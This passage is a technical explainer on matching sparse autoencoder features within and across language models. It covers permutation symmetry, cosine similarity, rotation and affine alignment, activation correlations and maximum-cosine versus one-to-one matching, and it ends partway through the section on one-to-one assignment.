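# Matching sparse autoencoder features between models, and what unmatched features show

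## What a sparse autoencoder learns and why its features have no fixed order

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network's internal parts produce its outputs.

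Researchers often want to know what two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have in common. Features learned in separate training runs have no shared names or numbering, so researchers have to match them, and some remain unmatched. What an unmatched feature means depends on how an SAE works and on what its training leaves undetermined.

### Activation vectors and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model's state for one token is a list of $d$ numbers called the activation vector, $h$. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, $d$ is 4,096. Most language models are transformers, in which the main activation vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum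 the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back to it.

Each number in an MLP block's activation vector is the activation of one neuron. (The MLP block is the part of each layer that contains ordinary neurons.) These numbers are hard to interpret individually because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue.

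One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between these directions does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

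Bricken and colleagues also give a reason for mixed neurons that doesn't involve crowding. In their example, a model has a single on/off neuron and receives four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

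Single coordinates of the residual stream are even less likely to have a meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates do have special significance in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. This finding falls far short of showing that each coordinate represents one concept.

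So researchers look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all $d$ coordinates. Their working assumption is that an activation vector is roughly a constant plus a weighted sum of a few of these directions, where each weight measures how strongly one feature is present.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE learns the directions and the weights together. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it consists of two lines:

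$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder, which turns $h$ into a list $z$ of $F$ activations, nearly all of them zero. The second is the decoder, which turns $z$ back into $\hat h$, an approximation of $h$. (Some papers subtract a bias from $h$ before encoding; this only changes the value of $b_{\text{enc}}$.) $F$, the SAE's width, is usually much larger than $d$. For an MLP block with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million features on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4.

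Each of the $F$ learned units is a feature, with an encoder direction (one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and a decoder direction (one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). To compute feature $i$'s activation $z_i$, the SAE takes the dot product of $h$ with row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds a bias, and applies $\sigma$, which sets weak or negative results to zero. It then multiplies column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by $z_i$ and adds the result to the reconstruction. The encoder direction thus determines when a feature is active and how strongly, and the decoder direction is what the feature contributes. Together, the decoder directions form the dictionary.

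Many papers call a unit in an SAE a "latent". *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses "feature" only for the concept that a latent may represent. This distinction is useful because a unit in an SAE and a concept in a model are different things.

A feature's encoder and decoder directions often start out the same, since Gao and colleagues, among others, initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, but they diverge during training. Bricken and colleagues found three features for different kinds of base64 strings (binary data written out as text). Their decoder directions were similar, but their encoder directions were further apart, which helps prevent an input meant for one feature from activating the other two. A feature may therefore match more closely across two SAEs in what it contributes than in when it fires. Anyone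 comparing SAEs has to choose which direction to compare, or use both.

Training adjusts all these weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

where the first term measures reconstruction error and the second, which some designs omit, pushes activations towards zero. The two designs that matter most for matching enforce sparsity differently. A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty sets negative responses to zero and adds the sum of the activations to the loss, which keeps few features active but also shrinks the activations of those that remain. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input, so that the researcher sets the number of active features directly.

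### Why the features have no order

That loss has no term for a concept, a label or a position in a list. The SAE starts from random weights, and which of its $F$ slots ends up with the Arabic-script feature depends on those initial values.

Paulo and Belrose make the point with a shuffled copy. Take a trained SAE, put the rows of its encoder matrix into a different order, and rearrange the columns of its decoder matrix to match. In symbols, let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of any vector it multiplies, and set

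$$W'_{\text{enc}} = P\,W_{\text{enc}}, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = P\,b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,P^{\top}$$

The new activations are $z' = Pz$, the same numbers in a different order. This holds because $\sigma$ treats all positions alike: ReLU acts on each entry separately, and TopK keeps the largest entries wherever they stand. The decoder then undoes the shuffle, since $P^{\top}P$ is the identity:

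$$\hat h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,P^{\top}P\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = \hat h$$

Reordering an SAE's features changes neither its reconstructions nor its sparsity penalty, because both are sums over the features and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The loss is therefore the same for every ordering. An SAE with 32,768 features has $32{,}768!$ equivalent orderings, a number with more than 130,000 digits, and training arrives at one of them by chance. Feature 512 of one SAE is no more related to feature 512 of another than to feature 9.

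Any method of comparing SAEs should, at a minimum, identify an SAE and its shuffled copy as having the same features. Subtracting one weight matrix from the other fails this test badly.

Standard SAEs with separate random starts have nothing to fix the order of their features, but some SAEs do. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They think another team's success in matching features between neighbouring layers of those models probably depended on this shared seed. Gerasimov and colleagues mention a design that deliberately imposes an order by training longer and longer prefixes of the feature list to reconstruct the activation on their own.

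### Why decoder directions have length one

The reconstruction doesn't determine the scale of each feature's activation and decoder column, just as it doesn't determine the features' order. In a ReLU SAE, multiplying a feature's encoder row and bias by a positive number $s$ multiplies its activation by $s$. Dividing its decoder column by $s$ then keeps its contribution to the reconstruction the same. For example, a feature with decoder column $(3, 4)$ and activation 2 contributes $(6, 8)$, as does a feature with column $(0.6, 0.8)$ and activation 10.

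This freedom is a problem under an L1 penalty, because the SAE could lower the penalty without losing accuracy by shrinking all its activations and lengthening all its decoder columns to match. The usual remedy is to keep every decoder column at length one during training, which *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), a paper on SAEs for vision models, describes as standard practice. Fixing the column's length also fixes $s$, so the activation alone indicates how strong the feature is.

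He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, also obtain unit-length decoder columns, but only after training. They let the lengths vary while training TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, then divide each decoder column by its length and multiply the matching encoder row and bias by that length. Normally, this rescaling could change which features a TopK SAE keeps, because a feature whose activation grows could push another out of the top $k$. They prevent this by ranking features on activation times column length, which rescaling does not affect.

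The factor $s$ must be positive because ReLU sets negative values to zero. Rescaling therefore can't turn a direction into its opposite, so the two are different features.

### Cosine similarity

With lengths out of the way, what remains to compare is where the directions point. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

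The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length one, the denominator (the product of their lengths) is 1, so the cosine equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

Take two toy SAEs with two features each, in a space of three dimensions. The first has decoder directions $a_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0, 0, 1)$. The second has $b_1 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and $b_2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$. All four have length one. For $a_1$ and $b_2$ the sum is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0 = 0.96$, an angle of about 16 degrees. The full set is:

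| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| $a_2$ | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Pairing the features by direction gives cosines of 0.96 and 0.80. Pairing them by number, $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$, gives 0.48 and 0, which makes the two dictionaries look as if they have little in common. Matching real dictionaries by direction takes the same calculation in thousands of dimensions, with tens of thousands of features on each side.

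### Three comparisons and one question

The calculation runs on any two lists of vectors of the same length, but its result means different things in three situations, depending on where the vectors came from.

When two SAEs learn from activations at the same place in the same model, any disagreement between their dictionaries comes from the SAEs. The SAEs may differ in random seed, width, design or training data. Their dictionaries disagree a lot even when only the seed differs.

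Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, for instance to make it follow instructions. The new model starts from the old one's weights and presumably keeps much of its internal structure, so a direction has a fair chance of meaning the same thing in both. He et al. rely on something like this when they test SAEs trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on an instruction-tuned version. When SAEs trained separately on the two models learn different features, the differences can come from the SAEs, the fine-tuning, or both.

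Independently trained models start from different random weights and may differ in size and architecture. The rotation argument of Elhage and colleagues implies that two such models could behave identically and still use entirely different directions. The raw cosine similarity between their SAE features is therefore uninformative until a researcher maps the two activation spaces into a common frame.

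Matching is attractive in the last two cases because it seems to offer a way to list what one model has and another lacks. Suppose the SAE of a fine-tuned model has a feature that fires when the model is about to refuse a request, and this feature has no close match in the base model's SAE. Fine-tuning may have created the feature, or the base model may represent the same thing and its SAE either failed to learn it or split it among several other features. The cos similarities would look the same either way. The feature is model-specific only in the first case, where one model represents it and the other does not. In the second case it is merely unmatched, because the two SAEs learned different dictionaries.

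Gerasimov and colleagues raise a version of this question within a single model, where the first explanation is impossible. When a feature does not reappear in a second SAE, they ask whether its direction is really missing from the new dictionary or whether the new SAE represents the same region of activation space with different directions.

A feature's absence from an SAE's dictionary is evidence of its absence from the model only if the dictionary is nearly complete. Paulo and Belrose note that many researchers hope for SAEs that list every feature in a model, and that this hope assumes a single correct list exists. Whether or not one exists, current SAEs are some way from complete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, its predictions worsened to the level the researchers would expect of a model trained with 10% of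 GPT-4's pretraining compute.

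## When features of two models can be compared by direction

Cosine similarity compares two decoder directions coordinate by coordinate, so it is meaningful only if each coordinate plays the same role in both models. This is always true for two SAEs trained at the same place in one model. It may not be true for SAEs trained on different models, in which case the cosine can be low for a feature that both models have, or high for two unrelated features.

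### The same features at different angles

Suppose model A has a residual stream of two dimensions. Its SAE has a feature for French text with decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and one for digits with direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Now build model B by the kind of rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe, turning A's whole stream and the matrices connected to it through 90 degrees, which sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. B behaves exactly like A. An SAE for B could have exactly the same two features, now at $(-0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The cosines are:

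| | B: French | B: digits |
|---|---|---|
| A: French | 0 | −1 |
| A: digits | 1 | 0 |

Each feature has a cosine of zero with its counterpart in the other model. A's digits feature has a cosine of one with B's French feature, so matching by direction would pair the wrong features.

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Let $R$ be a rotation matrix, so that $R^\top R$ is the identity, and let B's activation be $Rh$ wherever A's is $h$. If an SAE for A has encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ and decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$, an SAE for B with encoder $W_{\text{enc}}R^\top$ and decoder $R\,W_{\text{dec}}$ computes the same feature activations, because $W_{\text{enc}}R^\top R\,h = W_{\text{enc}}h$. A feature with decoder direction $v$ in A has direction $Rv$ in B. If $R$ is a random rotation of a $d$-dimensional stream, the cosine between $v$ and $Rv$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size,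 which is 0.04 for $d = 512$ and 0.016 for $d = 4{,}096$. Raw cosines between such models would be close to zero even if the models shared every feature.

Cosine similarity is undefined between feature directions from models of different width. Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, two small research models from EleutherAI, have widths of 512 and 768, and a dot product needs vectors with the same number of coordinates. Padding the shorter vector with zeros doesn't solve this, because the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of where to put the zeros. Directions from models of equal width may not be comparable either. Pythia-160m and Mamba-130m, which has a different architecture, both have a width of 768, but coordinate 1 of one has no known relation to coordinate 1 of the other.

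### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so it often keeps the residual stream's coordinates. Rotating the whole stream would not lower the loss, so gradient descent does not push the model toward a rotation. This is a reason to expect shared coordinates in a given pair of models, and it is easy to check by running both models on the same text and comparing their activations token by token.

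*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project published as a blog post, reports this check for two pairs of models. One pair is Mistral-7B and MetaMath, a version fine-tuned on maths problems. The other is Google's Gemma-2b and a version fine-tuned on Python code. It also reports how well an SAE trained on each base model works on the fine-tuned one without training the SAE further.

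| | Mistral-7B and MetaMath | Gemma-2b and Python version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Variance explained, base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Variance explained, fine-tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Added prediction loss, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Added prediction loss, fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Mean correlation of a feature's activations in the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

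Variance explained is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces. A value below zero means the SAE does worse than always guessing the average activation. Added loss is how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. By both measures, the Mistral SAE still works after fine-tuning, though less accurately, but the Gemma SAE is useless.

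About 10% of the sampled Gemma features still had activations that correlated above 0.8 across the two models, though the researchers allow that this could be noise. Each feature's direct effect on the output tokens was also nearly the same in both models, with a similarity of 0.95. The researchers withdrew this as evidence because they had computed both effects from the same decoder direction, so the figure mostly reflects how little the output matrix had changed.

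The Gemma pair may not be a base model and its fine-tune in the ordinary sense. The SAE came from the base model, while the Python version came from Gemma's instruction-tuned model. The post cites Kissane and colleagues, who found that Gemma-2b SAEs fail even on the instruction-tuned model and that the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models are unusually far apart. A commenter who used to work at Google guessed that Google had distilled the two separately, meaning that it trained each to imitate a larger model, perhaps from a common starting point. The guess fits the numbers. If it is right, the 0.67 is weak evidence of what ordinary fine-tuning does to coordinates, and it is a good reason not to rely on a model's label to tell how the model was trained. Two pairs are also too few to establish how high the activation cosine must be for directions to stay comparable.

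The activation cosine can also be high just because two models' activations share a large constant part, even if everything else differs. If the constant makes up two thirds of each activation's squared length and the remaining parts are at right angles, the cosine is still 0.67. Subtracting each model's average activation first removes this problem. The cosine also depends on the choice of text. The project used the SAEs' original training data and no special set of maths or code, where fine-tuning should have changed the models most.

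Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, is another small change that seems to leave the coordinates mostly in place. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that 50–80% of SAE features find a match above a cosine of 0.7 between a model and a lightly pruned copy. Only 1–4% do between two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds. A pruned copy can't be more like the original than the original is like itself, so the gap must come from the SAEs. The likeliest cause is that the SAEs in the pruning comparisons share a seed, since the paper uses seed 0 as its reference for them. Two SAEs can therefore learn different directions even when shared coordinates make it possible to match features by direction.

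### Fitting a map between two models

For independently trained models, a researcher can try to translate one activation space into the other before computing cosine similarities between features. The translation has to be learned from data, by running both models on the same text, recording the activations $h_t^A$ and $h_t^B$ at each token $t$, and finding a function that maps $h_t^A$ to $h_t^B$.

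Affine stitching uses a matrix and a constant. It picks the $M$ and $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \lVert M h_t^A + c - h_t^B \rVert^2$$

$M$ doesn't have to be square, so the two models can have different widths. A feature of A with decoder direction $v$ has direction $Mv$ in B's space, which can be rescaled to length one and compared with the directions of B's features by cosine. The constant $c$ cancels because it is the same before and after a feature changes the activation.

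Encoder directions need a map the other way. A feature of A reads its input through a dot product $e \cdot h^A$. To apply it to B, fit a second map from B to A, $h^A \approx N h^B + n$, and substitute:

$$e \cdot h^A \approx (N^\top e) \cdot h^B + e \cdot n$$

The encoder direction becomes $N^\top e$, and the last term becomes part of the bias. Unless the map is a rotation, the encoder and decoder directions change in different ways, so a feature may match on only one of them.

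The method assumes that the two spaces hold the same information and that a linear map can translate between them. Even when this is true, the map can hide shared features.

If model A is narrower than model B, the features mapped from A all lie in a subspace of B's stream. If A has 512 dimensions and B has 768, a typical direction in B's stream has only two thirds of its squared length inside that subspace, so no mapped feature can have a cosine above $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$ with it. A stricter matching threshold would leave features of B unmatched purely because of the difference in width.

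$M$ can also stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the angles between features. It has so many free parameters that, with 4,096 coordinates in A, it can generally fit 4,097 or fewer tokens perfectly even if the two models have nothing in common. Its accuracy is therefore meaningful only on text that wasn't used to fit it.

Procrustes alignment is stricter and allows only a rotation (or a reflection). *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) traces its use to the alignment of word vectors from different languages. It preserves all lengths and angles, so it can't distort the features' relations to each other, and at 512 dimensions it has about half as many free numbers as a square affine map. The calculation is short:

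1. Subtract each model's average activation.
2. Add up the products $h_t^B (h_t^A)^\top$ over all tokens to get a matrix $C$.
3. Factor it by singular value decomposition, $C = U \Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations or reflections and $\Sigma$ only stretches.
4. Drop the stretch and keep $R = UV^\top$.

This gives the best rotation because $\lVert R h^A - h^B \rVert^2$ equals $\lVert h^A \rVert^2 + \lVert h^B \rVert^2 - 2\,h^B \cdot R h^A$. The first two terms don't depend on $R$, so the task is to make the last dot product as large as possible on average, and $UV^\top$ does that. In the toy example, take the two feature directions as the activations and skip the centring. Then

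$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is already a rotation, and exactly the 90-degree turn that produced model B. After A's features go through it, each has a cosine of 1 with its twin.

A rotation assumes more than an affine map does, because the two spaces must have the same width and, apart from orientation, the same shape. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* describes rotation as too restrictive for models that differ in architecture or width, but it cites a case where rotation was enough. In a 2021 study, Csiszárik and colleagues aligned the later layers of convolutional networks with different random initializations as accurately by rotation as by a general linear map.

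### How far a rotation gets with Pythia

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested Procrustes alignment on nine copies of Pythia-70m that EleutherAI trained from different seeds. McCann, an independent researcher, trained an SAE on one copy and applied it to the others. Without alignment, average variance explained ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from the third of the six blocks onward. Using one rotation for each pair of models at each layer raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99.

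The fitted rotations look random. The distance between a rotation and the identity matrix satisfies $\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$, where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(R)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries and is close to zero for a random rotation. At $d = 512$ this predicts a distance of 32.00, and McCann measured an average of 31.99. Since the distance is zero when nothing has moved, it can also be used to check whether further training has changed a model's coordinates. Between an early and the final checkpoint of one Pythia run it was 16.81, about halfway to random, and the SAE failed there as well until McCann rotated the activations. This result comes from one layer of one run, and in a post on the same work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann calls it the most dubious part of the experiment. The two checkpoints also span nearly all of pretraining, which changes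 a model far more than a typical fine-tune does.

Good reconstruction after a rotation doesn't establish that the features match. In a much smaller model that McCann trained to check brackets, the SAE also reconstructed random noise that had the same mean and covariance as real activations but contained no features, explaining 94–98% of the variance. An SAE that can do this will reconstruct any activations with roughly the right mean and covariance, and the rotation gives the activations both.

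A better test is whether individual features fire on the same tokens. McCann ran the same SAE on the activations of two Pythia copies and correlated each feature's activations in one with its activations in the other. Applying the rotation raised the mean correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer, to between 0.25 and 0.44, and 15–51% of features passed 0.5. At most layers, though, more than half the features stayed below 0.5. These features may differ between the two models, or the true relation between the spaces may not be a rotation, and we can't tell which from the correlations.

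One of McCann's results doesn't fit the rest. SAEs trained separately on the Pythia copies had decoder directions with a mean best cosine of 0.91–0.93 before any rotation. If the streams really differ by a random rotation, the best cosine among several thousand candidates in 512 dimensions should be below 0.2. McCann interprets this as the decoders aligning while the encoders don't, but rotating the stream rotates both. Possibly the SAEs started from the same initial weights and stayed close to them, since McCann drew only 65,536 tokens of Pythia activations for training and evaluation. Raw decoder cosines would then measure the shared starting point. It is safer not to rely on these cosines until someone repeats the measurement with separately seeded, fully trained SAEs.

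### Comparing when features fire

The other remedy avoids directions altogether. Run both models on the same text and record how strongly each feature fires at each token. Two features that stand for the same thing should rise and fall together. The usual score is the Pearson correlation. If $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the activations of a feature of A and a feature of B at token $t$, and $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are their averages, then

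$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)(v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2}}$$

The result runs from −1 to 1. No coordinates of either stream appear in the formula, so rotations and differences in width don't matter.

The formula requires token $t$ to be the same token in both models. Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ between model families. One may keep "unhappiness" whole where another cuts it into three pieces, so every later position in the two lists is off by two. A researcher could pool activations over whole words, but this blurs features that respond to parts of words. The two main studies of this kind avoid the problem by comparing only models with the same tokeniser, which rules out many of the comparisons people most want to make.

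Two features that fire on exactly the same tokens can still look like a mediocre match, because the score also depends on how strongly they fire. Suppose two features fire on the same two tokens of a long text and nowhere else, one with strengths 4 and 1 and the other with 1 and 4. Their average activations are almost zero, so the correlation is about $(4 \times 1 + 1 \times 4)/(4^2 + 1^2) = 8/17 \approx 0.47$.

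### Do paired features have the same arrangement?

Correlation can pair features between two models, but it doesn't show whether the models arrange their features alike. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, examined both the pairs and the arrangement. They paired each feature of one SAE with the most correlated feature of the other, using 22,500 to 30,000 tokens of web text for most model pairs. They then discarded pairs that responded most to punctuation, blank space or padding, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs.

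They compared the decoder directions of the remaining feature pairs using two measures that ignore rotation. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the linear combinations that correlate best across the two sets, and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two features within each model and checks whether these distances fall in a similar order in both models. As a control, they shuffled the pairings at random and recomputed the scores.

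For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA gave 0.195, against 0.0004. Middle layers generally scored highest, and layer 0 showed no significant similarity to any layer. Small groups of features about one subject also matched. For example, 24 emotion features in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m scored 0.83 on SVCCA, against 0.15 when shuffled. Some groups, such as country features in Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, didn't score clearly better than chance.

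Random pairings are a fair control for whether the pairing carries information. The pairing clearly does, since the RSA of 0.195 is far above chance. But beating random pairings is weak evidence that two feature spaces are the same, and 0.195 is still far from agreement. Part of the shortfall may come from the measure itself, because nearly perpendicular unit vectors are all about 1.41 apart, which leaves little real variation in distance to rank.

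Lan and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-1-2B (which the transfer study calls Gemma-2b) and its instruction-tuned version, the pair of models on which Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs fail to transfer. About half the feature pairs passed the filters, and SVCCA reached 0.84, against 0.008 for random pairs. These correlations suggest that many of the features are still there after instruction tuning, in similar relations to each other, but that their coordinates have changed. A researcher who relied on raw directions could conclude instead that tuning had replaced most of the model's features.

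The discarded 70–90% of pairs are harder to interpret. Lan and colleagues decline to conclude that these features belong to one model only, and their controls support this caution. They kept 20–30% of Pythia pairs when using SAEs that EleutherAI trained on 8.2 billion tokens, but only 2–4% when using their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens. Poorly trained SAEs can therefore reduce the number of shared features found by a factor of five or more, even when the language models are the same.

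### A transformer and a Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared two architectures in *Towards Universality*. A transformer uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens, while Mamba carries a running summary forward from token to token. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of Pythia-160m and Mamba-130m, which share a tokeniser and a training set. Over one million tokens, they recorded each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any feature in any Mamba layer.

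The average was 0.68. To interpret it, they ran the same procedure on comparisons where less had changed:

| Pythia features compared with | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs of matching size and sparsity | under 0.2 |

Retraining only the SAEs lowers the average score from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Retraining the language model lowers it by another 0.08, and switching architecture by a further 0.04. About 60% of the total drop therefore occurs with no difference between the language models. The effect of architecture may be slightly larger than 0.04, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which gives each feature twice as many candidates for its highest correlation. Still, for more than 60% of features, the score with Mamba was within 0.05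 of the score with the other Pythia model.

To find out why some features had no close partner, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the ten text samples on which each feature fired most strongly and had it rate the feature's complexity and consistency. Features with a correlation near 1 were mostly simple and fired on a single token or part of a word. Complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can share a theme and still respond most strongly to different examples, as in the 0.47 calculation above. For example, two features that both fire on words for books and similar works had a correlation of only 0.36. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no recognisable meaning, and Wang and colleagues attributed these to noise in training.

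A low score can therefore mean that Mamba lacks the feature, that it has a version with different preferences, or that the feature was never meaningful. Wang and colleagues could not separate these cases and report that they failed to identify any architecture-specific features. Such features may still exist, since, as they point out, the SAEs may have missed rare features that do differ. The label "uninterpretable" is also weaker than it sounds, since it rests on another language model's assessment of ten samples. Their remedy, subtracting the score that the same feature gets with a second Pythia model, is still useful. A complex feature will score low in both comparisons, and only the difference between the scores is attributed to the architecture.

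### When the text is too narrow

Fitted maps and correlations both depend on the text run through the models. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 will fire about ten times in the million tokens used by Wang and colleagues, but most likely never in a sample of 30,000. If it never fires, its correlation has a zero denominator and is undefined, even if the other model has an exact match. Fitted maps have a milder version of this problem. Rare features contribute almost nothing to the total error, so a map may translate their directions badly even if it translates common ones well.

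Lan and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons with 90,000 tokens and with a different dataset, and the results changed little. But they computed those scores on the pairs that passed their filters, so the stability is not evidence about features that seldom fire.

Narrow text can also produce false matches. If the only computer code in a sample is a few Python loops, a feature for loops and a feature for code in general will fire on nearly the same tokens and correlate almost perfectly. Narrow samples are most a problem when the goal is to find what a model has gained. A feature that fine-tuning on medical notes has sharpened or added will barely fire on general web text, so the sample has to include enough medical notes for the feature to fire many times.

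## Maximum-cosine matching and one-to-one assignment

Comparing SAEs A and B starts with a table of cosines, where $S_{ij}$ is the cosine between the decoder directions of feature $i$ in A and feature $j$ in B, in shared coordinates. Maximum-cosine matching takes the largest entry in each row. One-to-one assignment takes the set of entries with the largest total that uses each row and column at most once. The two methods can disagree on a small table about which features the SAEs share, but they have so far given almost the same answer on real SAEs of equal width trained on the same model.

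### Nearest neighbours and their average

Maximum-cosine matching pairs each feature of A with whichever feature of B has the highest cosine with it. The average of these highest cosines is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{F_A} \sum_{i=1}^{F_A} \max_j S_{ij}$$

The score comes from experiments in which researchers knew the true features. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) generated artificial activations from a known set of directions and tested whether an SAE could recover those directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) likewise wanted every feature of two Pythia models to have a close counterpart in the dictionary. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so later comparisons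 use a second SAE's dictionary instead. The score then measures whether the two SAEs agree, which they could do even if both were wrong.

A test of recovery only has to check that each true direction appears among the learned ones, so extra learned directions don't lower the score. This makes MMCS asymmetric. Suppose B contains exact copies of A's 1,000 features plus 3,000 others, each with a maximum cosine of 0.2 with any feature in A. MMCS from A to B is 1, but from B to A it is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.40$.

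The score also rises with the number of candidates, because adding features to B can raise the maximum in each row but never lower it. Even random directions score above zero. For $F$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the best cosine is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln F / d}$, or about 0.16 for 32,768 features in 768 dimensions. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* therefore compares MMCS with its value for random dictionaries. In a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, with $d = 128$, SAEs from different seeds levelled off at an MMCS of 0.73, 2.44 times the random value of about 0.30. The SAEs' reconstruction loss had stopped improving by epoch 20, while MMCS kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, so a low score can also mean that training stopped too early.

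Maximum-cosine matching also lets several features share a partner. Take three features on each side, with these cosines:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| $a_2$ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| $a_3$ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The row maxima are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, so MMCS from A to B is 0.70. With a threshold of 0.7, a common choice, two of A's three features count as shared, but both match $b_1$. The column maxima are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.15, so MMCS from B to A is 0.57, and only $b_1$ passes the threshold. A researcher could correctly report either that two thirds of A's features have a match in B or that one third of B's features have a match in A.

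### One partner each

The usual way to rule out shared partners is older than SAEs. Li, Yosinski and colleagues matched neurons one to one in *Convergent Learning* (2015), a comparison of image-recognition networks trained from different random starts. For two dictionaries of equal width, the problem is to find the permutation $\pi$ that maximises the total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} S_{i,\pi(i)}$$

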